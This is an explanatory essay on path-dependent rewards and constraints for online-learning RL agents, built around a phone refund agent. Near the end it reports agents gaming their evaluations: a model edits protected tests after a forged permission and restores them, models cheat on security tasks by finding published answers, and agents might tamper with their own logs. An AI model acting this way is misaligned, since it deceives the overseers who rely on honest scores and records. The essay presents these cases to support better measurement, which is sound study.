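# Path-dependent objectives and constraints for agents that learn online in the real world

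## How an agent learns from actions that have real costs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, gets better at a task by acting, receiving a numerical reward and changing its behaviour to collect more reward. Many of its best-known successes came from games, mathematics problems and simulated robots, where a failed attempt uses only a little computing time. Agents now also place telephone calls, run commands on working computers and move machinery around people. Failed attempts at these tasks affect people, and even successful ones can do damage along the way. Path-dependent objectives are rewards and penalties that depend on how the agent reached its result. Path constraints are rules about how the agent may act, whether or not breaking them changes the result.

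In the example used from here on, a customer finds a wrong 40-dollar charge on a bill, and a phone agent that runs on a language model calls the company to get the money back. The agent must follow four rules. It must authenticate, meaning give the details that prove it acts for the customer, before it discusses the account. It may call only during business hours, nine to five on weekdays. It may make at most three calls about one dispute. If a representative refuses the refund, it must return the case to the customer and may not call again. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes a similar agent, which works through a bank's voice menu, waits on hold and takes up a billing dispute with whoever answers. The four rules here are a simplified set of the kind that applies to that agent.

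### States, actions, paths and returns

A *state* is the information about the current situation that the next step depends on. An *action* is one thing the agent does in a state, such as dialling a number or reading out a date of birth. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, and training changes it by adjusting the model's weights. A *trajectory*, or path, is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. A *rollout* is one attempt made using the current policy to produce training data.

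The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually discounted so that later rewards count less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. The quicker path therefore scores slightly better, even without an explicit rule about speed.

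A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model of a task made up of states, actions, a starting distribution, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, a reward function and a discount factor. The *Markov property* is the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, whatever came before. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a whole trajectory τ under a policy π as

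$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $d_0$ is the starting distribution and $T$ gives the transition probabilities. The agent's objective is the average return over trajectories that occur with these probabilities. Training can change only the π factors. The $T$ factors belong to the phone company, its menus and its staff, and since nobody has a formula for those, the agent has to find out about them by calling.

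An agent's objective can depend on the path without violating the Markov property, because the designer can include the relevant history in the state. If the phone agent's state held only its position in the voice menu, a first call and a fourth call would look identical. Adding a clock, a call counter and two flags, for authentication and refusal, is enough to tell them apart. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that using the entire history as the state makes any process Markov, though the state may then be too large to work with.

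*Regret* is how much less reward an agent collects while learning than a reference policy would have collected. If the best available policy would win 80 of 100 disputes and the learner wins 55 of its first 100, the regret is 25 refunds. Gazi and colleagues raise two practical objections to this measure. Nobody can observe regret in a live deployment, because that requires knowing how well the optimal policy does. And an algorithm with a good guarantee on its total regret can still perform very badly early on, while data are scarce, which matters a lot when early decisions affect someone's health.

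### Simulators, recorded data and live learning

How much harm a mistake does depends on where the rollouts come from. In a simulator that can be reset, a mistake does almost no harm. Gazi and colleagues give the example of the agent that beat champion human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. It trained entirely in simulation, where crashes hurt no one, and did not learn any further when it raced.

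A simulator can also restore an earlier state of a task, so the agent can try two actions from the same point and see which is better. *CoMAP* (2026), which trains language-model agents together with a predictive model of their environment, does this in its preparatory phase. That phase therefore suits simulated or sandboxed environments, but a live website, or a service whose actions have lasting side effects, would need a different procedure.

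Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a dataset collected once, by whatever policy was in use at the time, with no new rollouts. Levine and colleagues recommend it for fields where interaction is expensive, such as robotics, or dangerous, such as driving and health care. For the phone agent, the dataset might be ten thousand recorded calls by human staff, and training on them would harm no customers. But the new policy will eventually do something the staff never did, and the recordings contain no evidence about what happens next. Levine and colleagues call this mismatch distributional shift and treat it as one of the central difficulties of the approach. Some of the harm avoided during training then occurs after deployment instead.

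An agent that learns online learns from its own interactions as it acts, so its errors during learning have real consequences. These vary widely by application. *DynaWeb* (2026) lists unintended purchases, account modifications and data submissions among the things that can happen while training agents that operate websites. In the health apps that Gazi and colleagues review, a series of badly chosen messages may lead a person to delete the app, causing both harm and a loss of data.

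Online learning can have plenty of data. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor trains its coding model on users' live sessions. In each cycle of about five hours, Cursor gathers billions of tokens (word fragments), turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, runs the new version through test suites and releases it. In a live comparison, the new version's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor already had good simulated coding environments, but it chose to train on live sessions because users are much harder to simulate than computers.

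The phone agent is worse off in nearly every way. Its environment is mostly people, it gets few attempts, and some of what happens on a call can't be undone, whereas a programmer can usually discard a bad edit.

Several groups try to get the benefits of live learning with fewer live mistakes. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, have a language model build working copies of real websites, where an agent can practise and a program can check its success. *DynaWeb* trains a model to imitate the web and mixes simulated rollouts with real ones. Both approaches presumably inherit any errors in the copy. Li and Shi's work is motivated by live phone calls, but they ran their experiments on stand-ins such as system administration and customer-service tasks, because live calls do not permit large numbers of controlled repeat runs. They expect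 the mechanism to carry over to live calls but do not claim that the numbers will, and the live case remains untested.

### Rewarding the outcome

The simplest choice of reward in all of these settings is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether the task ended in success. When a program can check for success, this is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). For mathematics, the program compares the agent's final answer with a known one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule, a reward of 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. For software, the check can be a test suite. For the phone agent, it could be whether a 40-dollar credit appears on the account, so nobody would need to grade the conversation.

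A bare 1 or 0 is hard to use by itself, since a success on a task the agent nearly always completes carries less information than a success on one it nearly always fails. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), deals with this by training a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network and compares attempts with each other. The current policy produces a group of $G$ rollouts for one task, a verifier or reward model gives each a score $r_i$, and each rollout then receives an *advantage*:

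$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update raises the probability of a rollout's tokens if the rollout scored above its group's average, which gives it a positive advantage, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, including both the opening greeting and the sentence that won the refund. To keep any single update from going too far, GRPO uses PPO's clipping, which limits the incentive to change a token's probability sharply, and adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

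If two of four rollouts succeed, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. This calculation follows *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size when computing the variance. Dividing by one less than the group size, as statisticians often do, would give advantages of about ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention, and adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If all four rollouts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, which is known as a dead update.

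Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, notes that it gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. The effect is large in big groups. With 64 rollouts per question, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, a success gets +1 if half the rollouts succeed and about +7.9 if it is the only success. Without the division, the figures would be 0.5 and 0.98. Whether the extra weight helps probably depends on whether the lone success came from skill or luck.

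GRPO also needs several rollouts of the same task from the same starting point. This is easy with an algebra problem, but in a live dispute the company already has the first rollout on record when the second begins. Four rollouts of three calls each would also mean twelve calls about one 40-dollar charge, four times what the rules allow. A live system would have to group similar disputes from different customers or train outside live disputes, and either would make the comparison between rollouts less exact.

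### Two paths to one refund

Here are two trajectories for the phone agent. Both end with the money back on the customer's account.

| | Lawful path | Unlawful path |
|---|---|---|
| Call 1 | Tuesday, 10:05. The agent authenticates. The billing system is down, and the representative suggests trying after lunch. | Monday, 19:40. The agent authenticates and disputes the charge. The representative refuses the refund. |
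| Call 2 | Tuesday, 14:30. The agent authenticates and disputes the charge. The representative grants the refund. | Tuesday, 9:10. The agent authenticates and asks again. A second representative refuses. |
| Call 3 | None | Tuesday, 9:25. The agent authenticates and asks again. A third representative refuses. |
| Call 4 | None | Tuesday, 9:40. The agent skips authentication and disputes the charge. A lenient representative grants the refund. |
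| Refund | 40 dollars | 40 dollars |
| Outcome reward | 1 | 1 |
| Violations | 0 | 6 |

A *violation* is one breach of one rule, so a single call can contain several. The six violations are one call outside business hours, three calls after a refusal, one call over the limit of three, and one discussion of the account without authentication. Only the lawful path is a *clean success*, an episode in which the task succeeds with no violation.

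Suppose these two paths, which both end in a refund, are the successes in the group of four. In one failure, the agent authenticates, is refused on its first call and stops, as the rules require. In the other, it makes three permitted calls but is left on hold each time and never reaches anyone. Under the outcome reward, both successes get an advantage of +1 and both failures get −1.

It helps to keep three questions about this agent apart, because an answer to one can look like an answer to another.

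- How should one score the path? Six violations is one possible score for the unlawful path. Someone else might count four bad calls, or write off the whole episode, or treat the skipped authentication as far worse than ringing at 19:40. An auditor with the call logs could do any of this without training anything.
- How should training use the score? A designer might subtract a penalty from the outcome reward, attach the penalty to the particular action that broke the rule, or cap the expected number of violations, as a constrained MDP does. The choice affects which policy comes out at the end.
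- How can one limit harm while training is still going on? An agent that needs 500 disputes to learn the rules, and averages two violations in each, will have committed a thousand breaches before its record becomes spotless. In a simulator that hardly matters. On live telephone lines each breach happened to someone.

Progress on the last of these may not improve the policy itself. A filter that blocks dialling after five o'clock would have stopped the Monday evening call on the agent's first day of work, but a year later the policy behind the filter might still try to dial at 19:40.

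## Which rules about the path a reward can express

To train the phone agent to follow its rules, a designer has to turn them into numbers, which isn't possible for every rule. An outcome reward captures none of them, since it gave a 1 to both the lawful and the unlawful path. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls such rewards "consequentialist". The standard alternative is a per-step reward $R(s,a)$, which assigns a number to each action in each state. It is also called a Markov reward because it depends only on the current step.

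A per-step reward can easily express penalties that add up. For example, if the state includes a clock, the designer can subtract a point for every call made outside business hours, and the return then includes the total penalty.

Rules about history are harder. A per-step reward can penalise a call after a refusal only if the state records the refusal.

Other objectives depend on the whole distribution of trajectories, such as a limit on the average number of violations in the worst 5% of disputes. No score for individual paths, averaged over disputes, can rank policies the way this measure does. Suppose policy A never breaks a rule, policy B commits six violations in 5% of disputes, and policy C commits six in 10%, and neither B nor C breaks a rule otherwise. In the worst 5% of disputes the averages are 0, 6 and 6, so A ranks above B, and B and C tie. B and C differ only in how often a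 six-violation path replaces a clean one, so their average scores can tie only if both paths get the same score, but then A would tie with them too instead of ranking above them.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) proves a similar result for thresholds. A designer may want a certain path to occur at least half the time and not care how much more often it occurs. But any function that scores this path above the others will keep rewarding the agent for making it more frequent, even past that point.

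### A task that no per-step reward can express

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested a version of it. They considered three things a designer might mean by a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, each of which must have a higher expected return from the start than every unacceptable one
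- a partial ordering of policies, for example some good, some tolerable and some to avoid
- a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which can cover how the agent reaches a goal as well as whether it does.

For each of the three, they prove that there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express.

Their counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. In a version for the phone agent, it makes two calls and should lodge a formal complaint in exactly one of them. The state records only which call is in progress. Let $a$ and $b$ be the rewards for complaining and staying silent in call 1, let $c$ and $d$ be the corresponding rewards in call 2, and let γ be the discount factor.

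| Call 1 | Call 2 | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complain | Stay silent | $a + \gamma d$ | Yes |
| Stay silent | Complain | $b + \gamma c$ | Yes |
| Complain | Complain | $a + \gamma c$ | No |
| Stay silent | Stay silent | $b + \gamma d$ | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to $a + b + \gamma(c + d)$, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of the four numbers can give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones. Each policy produces a single trajectory, so the same equality rules out the corresponding orderings of policies and of trajectories.

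A reward can express a looser rule and still lead to odd behaviour. If the agent must complain at least once, a reward of 1 per complaint ranks all three acceptable policies above silence, but the agent will learn to complain twice. If the designer also requires the three acceptable policies to rank equally, no reward can meet both requirements.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. It relies on the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights are the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take each action in each state. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

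1. Compute these expected visit counts for every acceptable policy, and for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state. The latter form the "fringe".
2. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to have equal returns, and require each to beat every fringe policy by at least ε.
3. Use linear programming to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, return those rewards. Otherwise, report that no reward exists.

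Checking the fringe is enough because any policy can be turned into an optimal one by improving it one state at a time. A chain of improvements that starts outside the acceptable set must pass through the fringe to enter it. In the complaint example, both unacceptable policies are on the fringe. If each acceptable policy returns $V$, the returns of the two unacceptable policies must sum to at most $2V - 2\varepsilon$, but they sum to exactly $2V$, so $\varepsilon$ cannot be positive.

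Inexpressible tasks do not seem rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These environments are tiny and artificial, so the exact shares mean little for telephone calls. The theorem guarantees only that some environments contain inexpressible tasks. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates it as holding for every finite environment, which is too strong because a reward can pick out any set of actions when there is only one state.

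The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it requires the environment's transition probabilities, and nobody knows those for a phone company. Abel and colleagues also show that a task can be expressible by some reward in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them.

### Trade-offs, risk and what remains possible

A task is easy to express as a reward if it consists of following one desired policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows how to do this for any deterministic policy without memory: the reward is +1 when the agent's action matches the policy and −1 when it does not. To write this reward, though, the designer must already know what the agent should do in every state.

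In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) set a stricter standard, which requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. Training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward has to guide the agent's choice among imperfect ones. They apply this standard to three classes of task.

*Several objectives at once.* Suppose a designer has separate scores for refunds and violations and some rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a fixed weighted sum. The proof uses the same visit counts as the algorithm above. Write $m_\pi(s,a)$ for the discounted number of times that policy π is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$. Then

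$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, m_\pi(s,a)$$

is the policy's expected return, and it is linear in the visit counts. So is each of the separate scores $J_1,\dots,J_k$. If two policies agree on every separate score, the combined ranking has them tied, so a single reward that reproduces the ranking must give them equal returns. A linear function that cannot change while $k$ other linear functions stay fixed is a weighted sum of those $k$ functions (up to a constant). The remaining step is technical: the visit counts that policies can produce fill enough of the space for the argument to go through.

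This excludes the most natural way to state a limit, such as "as many refunds as possible, with at most 10 violations per 100 disputes."

| Policy | Refunds per 100 disputes | Violations per 100 disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 | 0 |
| Moderate | 55 | 10 |
| Reckless | 80 | 20 |

The moderate policy should rank first. With a fixed penalty equal to λ refunds per violation, it beats the cautious policy only if λ is below 0.5 and the reckless one only if λ is above 2.5, so no single value of λ ranks it first. Skalse and Abate also mention a 2022 result by Shuwa Miura, who formalised tasks as sets of acceptable policies and proved that constrained MDPs can express strictly more such tasks than Markov rewards can.

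Rewards also cannot express strict priorities, such as a rule that no number of refunds justifies leaking a customer's details. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more generally that rewards can encode only goals whose parts can all be compared and traded against each other. A large enough penalty can imitate a strict priority when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, so this limit may matter less in practice than the one on averages.

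*Risk.* Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists model such caution by applying a concave function to the payoff, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce the effect of applying such a function to the return. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and a new reward ranks all conceivable trajectories as the old one did, then the new return is the old one rescaled and shifted, so the agent's attitude to gambles stays the same. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already collected, which a per-step reward ignores. Environments shaped like a tree, where each state can be reached by only one path, are an exception.

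*Possibility.* Some rules concern what an agent could still do. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks and give the example that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. For the phone agent, the rule might be never to accept a settlement that rules out an appeal. In a single known environment, an ordinary reward can express this rule, because the designer can list the states from which no appeal is possible and penalise entering them. No single reward can express it across all environments, except where the modal condition makes no real difference. The designer would need a new list for every company, and making the list is most of the work of applying the rule.

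### Adding memory to the state

The standard fix for rules about history is to add the missing information to the state. In the complaint task, the state in call 2 must also record whether the agent complained in call 1. The reward can then be 1 in call 2 if the agent's action there leaves the total at exactly one complaint, and 0 otherwise. Both acceptable policies now have a return of γ, and both unacceptable ones have a return of 0.

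The phone agent's refusal rule needs an automaton with two states:

| Memory | Event | New memory | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal yet | Agent dials | No refusal yet | 0 |
| No refusal yet | Representative refuses | Refused | 0 |
| Refused | Agent dials | Refused | −1 |
| Refused | Representative refuses | Refused | 0 |

On the unlawful path from the previous section, the memory changes to "refused" during call 1, and the agent loses a point for each of calls 2, 3 and 4. The three-call budget needs a counter that runs from 0 to 3. Each time the agent dials, the counter goes up by one until it reaches 3. After that, the agent loses a point for each further call, and the counter stays at 3.

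Suppose the state without memory is one of 50 positions in a call. Adding the refusal flag doubles the number of states, and adding the counter multiplies it by four, which makes 400. In 50 of these, a refusal has occurred before any call, which is impossible, so 350 remain. Flags for authentication and business hours bring the total to 1,600, including impossible states, which is still small. But an agent that handles ten disputes at once needs a separate refusal flag and counter for each. Each flag and counter together have eight combinations, so ten disputes have 8¹⁰, over a billion.

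A *reward machine* is the general form of this device. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) gives Toro Icarte and colleagues' definition, in which a reward machine has a finite set of memory states, an initial state, a function that updates the state after each event, and a function that outputs a reward. A separate labelling function turns raw experience into events such as "refused". Labelling may well be the hardest part for a phone agent, since a representative can refuse without using the word.

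The policy also needs the memory as an input. If only the reward program has a record of the refusal, the agent gets different rewards in situations that look identical to it and can learn only an average response.

When nobody has written the automaton, a program can try to infer it. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) starts with every candidate machine that fits the behaviour seen so far. It then queries the longer trajectories that should eliminate candidates fastest, and a well-chosen query can remove half of them.

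### Writing rules in temporal logic

Few designers want to draw automata by hand. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences, with operators such as "next", "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until". The refusal rule becomes

$$\Box(\text{refused} \rightarrow \Box\,\neg\text{dial})$$

or "at every moment, if a refusal has just occurred, the agent never dials from then on". Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, use a version of LTL for finite sequences. They translate each formula into an automaton and combine the automata with the original states. The result is an ordinary MDP, and its best policy is also best for the original problem with history-dependent rewards. A filter can run the same kind of automaton to block a forbidden call before it happens, or to enforce a budget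 at every moment.

A correct translation of a rule can still produce a bad reward. Neufeld and colleagues first tried rewarding a merchant in a simple game at every step on which it complied with a rule against taking wood from trees. The merchant complied whenever there was no tree nearby, so it could earn the reward by lingering elsewhere. In one small example with a discount factor of 0.9, the reward had to exceed about 103 to stop the merchant taking wood and stay below about 60 to stop it lingering, so no value did both. They switched to penalising violations only. A phone agent rewarded for every minute without a forbidden call might similarly learn to stay on hold.

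LTL belongs to a wider class of properties, the *ω-regular* properties, that automata can check on infinite sequences. The class includes safety (nothing bad ever happens), reachability (something good eventually happens) and fairness (something good keeps happening). *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that must satisfy such a property with certainty while maximising an ordinary reward. When some policy can satisfy a safety rule for certain, a modified reward is enough to find the best policy that does so. With reachability or fairness, there may be no best policy. Suppose the phone agent must eventually hand a case back but earns a reward for each day it keeps it. Waiting another day always adds a little more reward, but the agent breaks the rule if it waits forever. Zeitler and colleagues show that a policy with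 finite memory can get as close to the best possible reward as one likes, though a deadline would be simpler for the phone agent.

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, let the designer set a minimum probability instead, such as avoiding unsafe states in at least 90% of runs. In their example, one action is always safe and reaches the target half the time, while the other leads to an unsafe state 40% of the time. The best policy picks the riskier action with probability one quarter, so the chance of reaching an unsafe state is exactly the permitted 10%. In general, the best policy may choose at random at the start between a safer and a more effective way of acting, then stick with that choice. Customers might object to chance deciding which of them get the riskier treatment. Wagner and colleagues' learning algorithm reaches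 the best policy in the limit, and they note that no algorithm for this problem can guarantee a good policy within a finite time.

None of these languages can express everything the others can. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating objectives and found that reward machines and LTL can each express rankings that the other cannot. An LTL formula is either true or false of a path, so it can sort paths into only two grades and cannot rank no violations above one and one above six. A reward machine with discounting cannot express a strict "never". If an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a forbidden call at each step and runs forever, it will almost surely make one, so its probability of satisfying "never" is zero, but its discounted penalty may be tiny. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no option is both the most expressive and easy to optimise.

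### Scoring a path by its worst moment

Some objectives depend on every step but are not sums. A designer may want a robot to keep its smallest distance from people as large as possible, for instance. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, convert such objectives into ordinary rewards. Let $x_t$ be the quantity measured at step $t$, and let $F_t$ be the value of the objective $f$ on all the measurements up to and including that step. The agent's reward is the change in this value:

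$$r_t = F_t - F_{t-1}$$

with $r_0 = x_0$ at the first step when $f$ is a minimum. When the rewards are added up, every intermediate value of $f$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the final value remains. This is known as telescoping. For a minimum, the memory holds one number, the smallest distance so far:

| Step | Distance (cm) | Smallest so far (cm) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
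| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 35 | 35 | −45 |
| 2 | 50 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | −15 |

The rewards sum to 20, the smallest distance on the path. Nägele and colleagues prove that the expected return equals the expected value of $f$ for every policy that uses the memory, so the new reward meets Skalse and Abate's requirement that a reward rank policies correctly. It can also express risk aversion defined by a concave function of the return, since the memory can hold the total collected so far. The designer does not need to know the transition probabilities.

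The memory needed depends on the objective. A minimum or maximum requires storing one number. The Sharpe ratio, an investment's average gain divided by the standard deviation of its gains, requires three. An arbitrary objective may require the whole list of past measurements, which grows with the path.

The experiments had mixed results. In a simulated moon landing, agents trained to limit their maximum speed got a consistently better trade-off between speed and the other goals than agents penalised for the sum of squared speeds. In a stock-trading task, training on the exact Sharpe ratio instead of a standard approximation raised the ratio from 10.51 to 13.33 in the training years. The improvement did not carry over to later test years, when the two methods scored 0.51 and 0.53.

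The same telescoping works for language models. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that any reward for a complete response can be split exactly into a reward for each token, provided the model's internal representation is different for every partial response.

### How much a richer state can do

An obvious reply to all these impossibility results is that the designer left too much out of the state. If the state includes the full history, any process is Markov, as Gazi and colleagues noted. Each history can then be reached in only one way, which gives the tree shape that Skalse and Abate list as an exception. For most practical rules, this reply seems right. The phone agent's four rules need only a clock, a counter and two flags, and a language-model agent can read its call log.

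Abel and colleagues anticipated the reply and answer that they study environments whose states are already fixed, and that rewards based on whole histories may be poor targets for learning because the number of histories grows so quickly with length. A compact automaton often solves the second problem. An agent that treats every call log as a new state would never see the same state twice, but one with a refusal flag can apply what it learned in one dispute to the next.

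Memory doesn't help with facts the agent never observes. If a representative promises to look into the charge and then records a refusal after hanging up, the flag stays unset and the next call breaks the rule. An auditor with the company's records could still penalise that call, but the agent can't tell it apart from a permitted one. At best, the agent learns how often such promises turn into refusals, and makes fewer calls.

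Memory also does not help with objectives that compare whole policies, such as the limit on the worst 5% of disputes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions preferences must meet for Sutton's proposal to hold, and its result covers agents that remember their whole history. As Abel and Ho summarise it, the preferences must satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility and a fifth about time. One of the classical axioms, independence, says that if one option is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed in equal measure with a third. The worst-5% ranking breaks this axiom. A policy that never violates a rule ranks above one that commits six violations in every dispute. But if each is mixed half and half with the six-violation policy, the worst 5% of disputes have six violations each in both cases, so the two mixtures tie. A designer who wants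 such a limit therefore has to state it separately from the reward.

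## Measuring how an agent reached its result

Someone has to count violations to apply a limit on them, whether the designer builds the limit into the reward or states it separately. This can be hard because many logs leave out facts needed to tell whether the agent broke a rule.

### What to record

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) records an attempt as the user's request, a list of steps and the agent's final reply. Each step contains the agent's stated reasoning, the command it sent to a tool and the result. The phone agent's log also needs call times, authentications and refusals. An agent that is still learning changes from week to week, so each entry should also include the policy version that produced it.

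Comparing the world before and after an attempt can miss a breach. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks that they could not complete without editing a protected test file. Zhang logged every write command and also checked the state of the file. In one episode, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, acting on a forged permission, edited the tests and restored them on its next turn. The file ended up unchanged, but Zhang counts the edit as a breach. A phone agent does something similar if it discloses an account number and then asks the representative to forget it, except that the disclosure cannot be undone.

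Zhang also counts attempted edits. For live learning, it makes sense to log attempts separately from completed actions, so that blocked calls do not count as harm done.

A record of tool calls cannot show that an agent used a document someone pasted into its prompt, because no tool call fetched it, as Flynt (2026) points out in *GroundEval*. An agent might also tamper with its own record. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation group METR, contains no case of an agent erasing evidence from its logs or effectively disabling a monitor, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident in it. Storing the log where the agent cannot write to it is still a simple precaution.

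### From a record to a score

The *success rate* is the share of episodes that end in success. *Violations per episode* is the total number of violations divided by the number of episodes, failures included. The *clean success rate* is the share of episodes that succeed with no violation. Suppose two phone agents handle 100 disputes each:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 90 | 75 |
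| Successes with at least one violation | 60 | 3 |
| Clean successes | 30 | 72 |

Agent A leads by 15 on success but trails by 42 on clean success, because clean success treats a refund won by breaking the rules as worthless. If such a refund is worth a fraction $w$ of a clean one, A scores $30 + 60w$ and B scores $72 + 3w$, so A scores higher only when $w$ is above about 0.74. A customer who just wants the 40 dollars back might value a rule-breaking refund that highly, but the phone company presumably would not.

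Clean success does not measure what happens in failed episodes. In its 25 failures, agent B may have stopped after a refusal, or it may have made several forbidden calls and still lost. Violations per episode would distinguish these cases, but the average does not show how violations are distributed. Over 100 disputes, 60 violations in one dispute and one violation in each of 60 disputes both average 0.6 per episode.

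Agents' pass rates can be much lower when passes obtained by cheating are excluded. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 offensive-security tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. In the other passes, they took shortcuts such as searching the internet for a published solution or reading the answer from the test's files. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold.

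Violations also differ in how much harm they do. A *severity-weighted cost* assigns a weight to each kind of violation and adds up the weights along the path. Suppose a call outside business hours or over the limit has a weight of 1, a call after a refusal has a weight of 3, and discussing the account without authentication has a weight of 10. The unlawful path from the opening example then has a severity-weighted cost of 1 + 1 + 9 + 10 = 21, and nearly half of that comes from a single skipped authentication. People will disagree about the weights, so the raw counts should be reported too.

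The weights could reasonably depend on how hard the damage is to undo. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* sorts 3,607 reports from users of AI agents on such a scale. It rates 40.7% as doing no real damage, 38.1% as a recoverable loss, 17.1% as taking real effort or expense to recover from, and 3.4% as irreversible or critical. These shares don't show how often each level occurs, because a language model did the sorting, nobody verified the incidents, and people tend not to post about uneventful sessions. The scale is still useful. An evaluator can count a violation even after the damage is repaired, since otherwise an agent could repeatedly cause and repair damage without the violations being counted. The evaluator can also record whether anyone reversed the damage, who did it and what the repair took.

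Some evaluators fold everything into one number. Flynt combines a score for the answer with a score for the path and then multiplies by a compliance factor:

$$S_{\text{adj}} = (w_a S_{\text{answer}} + w_t S_{\text{path}})(1-v)^2$$

where $w_a$ and $w_t$ are weights and $v$ is the violation rate over the run's tool calls. At a rate of 25% the agent keeps 56% of its score, and at 50% it keeps a quarter. Squaring stops good answers from compensating for a high violation rate. But because $v$ is a rate, harmless calls dilute it. One forbidden call among four cuts the score to 56%, while the same call among forty leaves 95%.

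*TRACE* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scores research agents by raising efficiency and reasoning quality each to a chosen power and multiplying the results, but gives zero whenever the final answer is wrong. Because the components are multiplied, a very weak one pulls down the whole score. Like clean success, the zero rule gives the same score to a failure that leaked a customer's data and one that harmed nobody.

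### Scoring the learning run

An evaluator can apply any of these measures to a finished policy or to the training that produced it. For an agent that learns on live calls the second matters just as much. Suppose two phone agents each learn from 500 disputes, and the evaluator groups the disputes into blocks of 100:

| Disputes | Fast learner: clean successes | Fast learner: violations | Careful learner: clean successes | Careful learner: violations |
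|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 20 | 180 | 20 | 30 |
| 101–200 | 45 | 90 | 35 | 20 |
| 201–300 | 70 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| 301–400 | 72 | 3 | 65 | 4 |
| 401–500 | 72 | 0 | 72 | 0 |

The bottom row is the same for both, so a test of the final policies would rate them equal. The fast learner committed 293 violations on the way there and the careful one 64. Three measures bring out the difference:

- *Violations before competence.* The evaluator fixes a threshold in advance, here 70 clean successes in a block, and counts every violation up to the end of the first block that reaches it. The fast learner has 290 and the careful learner 64.
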